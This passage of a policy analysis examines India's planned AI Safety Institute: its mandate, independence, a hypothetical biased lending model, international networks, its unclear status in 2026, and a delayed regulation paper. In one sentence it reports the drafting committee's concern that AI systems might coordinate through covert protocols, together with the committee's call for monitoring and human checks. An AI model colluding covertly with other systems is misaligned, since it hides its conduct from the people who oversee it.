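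In October 2024 Sridhar cited reports that the planned institute would share information on AI frameworks with other countries. International work was not in the mandate in May 2025, but the drafting committee included it again in November. The omission may mean little, since the ministry could send its own officials to meetings, although an organisation that applied to be a partner in 2025 had no particular reason to offer work on joint tests with foreign institutes.

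The government was more ambitious than Mohanty and Sahu in one respect. None of the four functions they proposed involves preparing for more capable AI systems. IndiaAI made this a quarter of the institute's mandate, though it did not define such systems. The drafting committee was a little more specific. It described AI systems that might coordinate with each other through covert protocols, and recommended forecasting by the institute, as well as monitoring, audit trails and human checks at critical points.

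The institute differs most from the proposal in its independence. It is part of the mission that funds Indian models, and the mission has a financial stake in them. According to the Guidelines, four startups are receiving help with their computing costs in the first phase, and 60% of that support is equity. A poor test result could therefore reduce the value of the mission's investments. University partners may be freer to speak, but they depend on the hub for their assignments. A rule preventing the hub from deciding alone whether to test mission-funded models would help.

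Neither the proposed institute nor the one India announced has any power to punish. The rules that others would enforce are still unsettled. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). The paper would be the basis for a "techno-legal" framework, a term the drafting committee uses to mean building legal requirements into the design of AI systems. By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

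### An illustration: a biased credit-scoring system

In a hypothetical case, a lender buys a model that scores loan applicants. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 80% of the men but only 60% of the women. Nobody programmed the model to favour men, but it learned from past loans, most of which went to men.

Mohanty and Sahu include credit scoring among the uses people generally regard as high-risk. Under their division of labour, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, would take the lead. It would receive complaints and demand the lender's records, and could ask the safety institute to examine the model. The institute would report its findings, and the central bank would decide whether to order a change or impose a penalty. MeitY would have set baseline requirements for all sectors, perhaps including a test for bias before deployment. If the same model also set insurance premiums,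 the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate the regulators. Mohanty and Sahu also suggested a new right to object to automated decisions, which an applicant refused credit could use.

The test is hard to run because the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, not how many of the women it refused would have repaid. A tester would have to estimate that number, perhaps from other lenders' records or by having the lender approve a random sample of applicants the model had rejected. This takes statistical skill, which the institute is supposed to have, and authority over the lender, which only the central bank has. Separating expertise from enforcement works in a case like this only if the two bodies cooperate closely.

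In the institute as announced, the hub would pass the technical work to a Cell. IIIT Delhi would be a natural choice if it were a partner, because its certification project assesses the risk of bias, chooses measures of fairness, and then tests the system. It could examine the system better than a small central staff could. However, the call for partners does not set out how a regulator would request a test, and the lender would have no evident duty to give a university its customers' data, so the central bank would have to obtain the data and pass them on. Companies can also host Cells, so the hub would need to avoid assigning the case to a firm that sells scoring models.

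The Guidelines bring the arrangement closer to the one Mohanty and Sahu proposed. The central bank enforces, the institute gives technical guidance, and the AI Governance Group deals with problems that cross sectors. But the central bank's own committee on AI recommended a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off "aberrations", and the Guidelines note this while leaving the decision to each regulator. A lender whose model was biased against women could argue that this was its first offence, but would have more trouble calling it a one-off, since the same bias would have affected every woman who applied.

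## The Global South role and the institute's status in 2026

### India and the international network

In November 2025 the drafting committee made the safety institute India's representative in the international network of AI safety institutes. India was not a member of the network and does not appear to have joined since. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December 2025.

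The members had met in San Diego the week before. They confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator. The name now fits the network's work, which is mostly about how to test AI models well. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what the members agree on. Testers should decide beforehand what they want to find out, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and say how uncertain the results are. They should also consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures, because its safeguards may not work equally well everywhere. The members had not settled how much to publish when details of a test might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, or how best to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

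India would have the most to offer on languages. The members agree on the principle, but someone still has to write the tests and find speakers who can judge the answers.

It is not clear why India has stayed out. Kenya is a member even though it, like India, did not sign the Seoul statement of intent in May 2024, so not signing did not rule out joining later. India may have had no working institute to represent it, or it may have preferred to keep some distance from the group. The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, so India would have hosted them without being a member.

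India has stayed in the political talks without an institute, which further weakens Mohanty and Bharadwaj's diplomatic argument. Besides hosting the summit, it sent a minister to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. He said that developing countries had to close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In November India signed a US-led declaration on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI. The signatories plan working groups, and the five proposed subjects include AI security and resilience, according to Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). Six of the ten signatories also belong to the testing network, so India may work with them on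 some of the same problems anyway.

India stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China set up in Shanghai with 29 participating countries. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) warned that this could isolate India, since many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies had joined.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

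On 20 February 2026, during the summit, five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) has a transcript of the event. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said that many developing countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thought civil society groups could fill part of the gap, because they work close to where people use AI and notice risks that laboratory tests miss.

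Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi. A pregnant woman tells a health advice system that her waters have broken, which means she should go to a clinic at once. Translated literally into English, her words mean that she threw away water. A model could score very well on an English test of medical knowledge and still miss the emergency.

The network announced five projects for its first year:

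- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- work on public procurement, so that governments can use test results when they buy AI
- better methods of evaluation, including work on labour markets
- evaluations of AI tools for doctors and other health workers

The Indian government helped start the network but does not run it. Abhishek Singh, a leader of the IndiaAI Mission, said his team had begun discussing the idea with Aneja a few months earlier, and he promised the mission's support. He also hoped the network would help companies keep the promises they had just made at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual performance benchmarks. Aneja expected the Indian safety institute to join the steering committee. The transcript has "the Indian AC", which is almost certainly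 an error for "AISI".

This arrangement gives a group of non-profits and universities part of the institute's mandate, particularly the benchmarks. This is a reasonable start, but the network cannot replace a state body. A company might share usage figures with it but would be less likely to hand over an unreleased model, and ministries do not have to take its advice. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that many people evaluating models could only do so from outside, and that researchers in developing countries lacked the computing power for the work. None of the network's five projects would provide the cheap computing or the laboratory that Chaudhuri proposed.

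The network is also close to the people who drafted India's policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines, heads the IIT Madras centre and sits on the network's scientific council. In *AI Governance In South Asia*, Mohanty, a member of that committee, reports being an associate research fellow at the centre. These ties should make it easier for the network and the institute to divide the work, but they also make the network a less obvious source of outside criticism if the institute does badly.

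Ravindran said the organisers had originally imagined the network as part of the international network, representing countries that had no voice there. This is close to the bridge between North and South that some people had wanted India to be in 2024. But Kenya is the only developing country Thigo could name in the international network, and it is better placed than India to take the findings there. Ravindran also complained that there were too many similar projects, including networks in Africa and China and another under the UN, and said they would have to coordinate to avoid competing for the same money. He suggested choosing problems that no country could solve alone.

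At another summit session, on international coordination on AI safety, ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts discussed how developing economies could act collectively on standards and avoid being "rule-takers", according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, published by the Indian government's National e-Governance Division. Collective action still needs people who can draft standards and defend them in technical meetings, and few developing countries have many of them to spare.

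Mohanty told the news agency ANI that week that India's approach was "light-touch, agile, flexible", with intervention on specific risks such as deepfakes, and that he thought other developing countries could follow it (Lokmat Times, *India positions balanced AI regulation as model for global south*, 2026). He and Sahu had made a similar prediction two years earlier. His reported remarks do not mention the safety institute. That may only reflect what the agency asked him, but combining light rules with targeted intervention requires somebody to identify the right risks.

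### Whether designs from richer countries transfer

The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi studied what new institutes in developing countries could learn from existing ones. It launched its report on 6 November 2025, the day after MeitY published the Guidelines, according to its *Operationalising AI Safety* (2025). The researchers compared the structure, aims and functions of existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China. The centre's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* concludes that new institutes may not be able to fully replicate the experience of existing ones.

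The researchers give several reasons, some of which apply to India better than others. One is that developing countries have less money and fewer technical resources, which is a serious obstacle for a small country. The researchers also mention allocation, which looks more like India's problem, since safety gets so little of the AI mission's budget.

A second reason is that local risks differ. Bias and low digital literacy matter a great deal in India, and an institute copied from the British one might neglect them. Judging by the first projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, India has not neglected these risks so far.

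The researchers also worry about a global shift from safety towards innovation. The names, at least, have changed. Ravindran said at the launch in February that he could no longer call the international network a network of safety institutes. If an Indian institute followed its foreign counterparts, its priorities could change whenever theirs did.

The argument is weaker for tests of the most capable models. An AI system that can find and exploit a flaw in banking software threatens banks in Mumbai and London in much the same way. Methods for measuring that ability should transfer fairly well if India has the staff, the computing power and access to the model.

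The centre recommends that institutes in developing countries include government, industry, academics and civil society in their governance. IndiaAI has invited outside organisations to do the institute's work, but that alone does not give them a say in how it is run. A civil society group on a governing board would be better placed to ask why a test had not taken place than a partner waiting for its next assignment.

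### Whether the institute exists

Officials have described the institute in ways that are hard to reconcile:

- The title of IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), from 31 January 2025, has India "establishing" the institute, but the text says that it "will be set up".
- In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau listed it among the new institutions that India was establishing.
- In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) told readers that the institute "is working" to build safety and trust, with eight projects under way.
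- About a year after the call for partners closed, a minister told Parliament that it was still "being established".
- On 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, said that the mission would add projects after the institute's formal constitution, according to Business Standard.

The magazine was most likely counting the pillar's research projects, which researchers have been working on, as the institute's work. Shrivastava put the number of projects at 13, which matches the eight announced in January 2025 plus the five from the second funding round. If these are the same projects, the mission had added none since that round, and further growth was waiting for the institute.

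As of early December 2026, MeitY does not appear to have published an order constituting the institute, appointed a director, given it its own budget or released the results of any model test. It could have done some of this privately. Until the institute is formally constituted, it is unclear who would sign a confidentiality agreement with an AI company, who would be accountable if an unreleased model leaked, or who would take the seat that Aneja had offered on her network's steering committee.

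Mayank Vatsa of IIT Jodhpur said that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Testers use it to compare models or check whether a new version is worse than the last.

Vatsa's "not a single one" may be too strong, depending on what counts as a safety benchmark and how much foreign help is allowed. At the February launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft had described how her company's researchers built evaluations with communities and outside partners, but Vatsa was asking for benchmarks that India had developed independently. The government had also conceded much of his point when Singh said at the same launch that India lacked benchmarks for testing how models handle prompts in its 22 official languages. The institute's mandate had included Indian benchmarks since May 2025.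 IIT Jodhpur has one of the funded projects, so Vatsa's criticism came from within the institutions the government was relying on.

On 1 October, twenty months after the government had announced an AI Safety Institute, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) also pressed for faster action. It warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. A few days earlier, US President Donald Trump and leading technology companies had signed a voluntary safety pact. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), Indian industry experts responded that India should write its own framework, suited to its languages and to an industry that mostly builds applications, but they disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

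After the US and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents, Shrivastava argued that they should not decide the rules without India and other countries. He has a good case, but India would be more persuasive in such talks if it could bring its own test results.

### The new governance bodies and the delayed consultation

The government moved faster on the bodies that the institute is supposed to advise. In April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, a version of the coordinating group that the drafting committee had recommended. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* lists its members and duties. Vaishnaw chairs it and his junior minister is vice-chair. The other eight members include the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog and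 a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, but the safety institute has no seat.

The group is to coordinate policy, study emerging risks and gaps in regulation, and prepare for AI's effects on jobs. It will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The stated criteria are the availability of data, skills and legal frameworks, and the capacity to absorb labour-market changes. An unsafe AI system could meet all of these, so the institute's test results would be an obvious addition.

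The drafting committee had wanted regulators in the group, but Nadkarni points out in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that MeitY left out the Reserve Bank of India, the telecoms and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board, among others. The group's duties include coordinating with sector regulators. But the Reserve Bank, which would have to act on a biased lending model, has no seat when the group decides which uses of AI are ready.

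MeitY also set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the committee, and its members include industry associations and academics, Ravindran among them. The committee may become the institute's main route to ministers. If it does, MeitY would run the institute, chair the committee that interprets its findings, and supply the chair of the group that acts on them. Mohanty and Sahu's plan would have put at least the coordination outside the ministry.

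Meanwhile the government was becoming more willing to legislate. Kumar (2026) reports in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said in July 2026 that India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks changed. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper and called safety "the most important point", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also wanted the paper to cover deepfakes and the retraining of workers, and expected industry to take primary responsibility for managing the risks. He argued that regulating AI would require technical solutions as well as a law, according to Aryan (2026) in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*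 (2026) reports that two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law.

Mohanty and Sahu had proposed that the government first gather evidence of harm, with the institute's help, and then decide whether it needed new rules. Vaishnaw had decided in favour of a law before the institute could supply much evidence. He may still be right, since a government can see that deepfakes are a problem without having its own laboratory. But technical requirements are harder to write without a laboratory, because somebody has to check whether they work.

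The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and Hindustan Times noted that the delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The ministry blamed advanced models for the delay. A working institute could have told it what those models could do and which Indian systems were exposed. Without one, officials have to rely on developers, foreign governments and whatever expertise they can borrow from universities.
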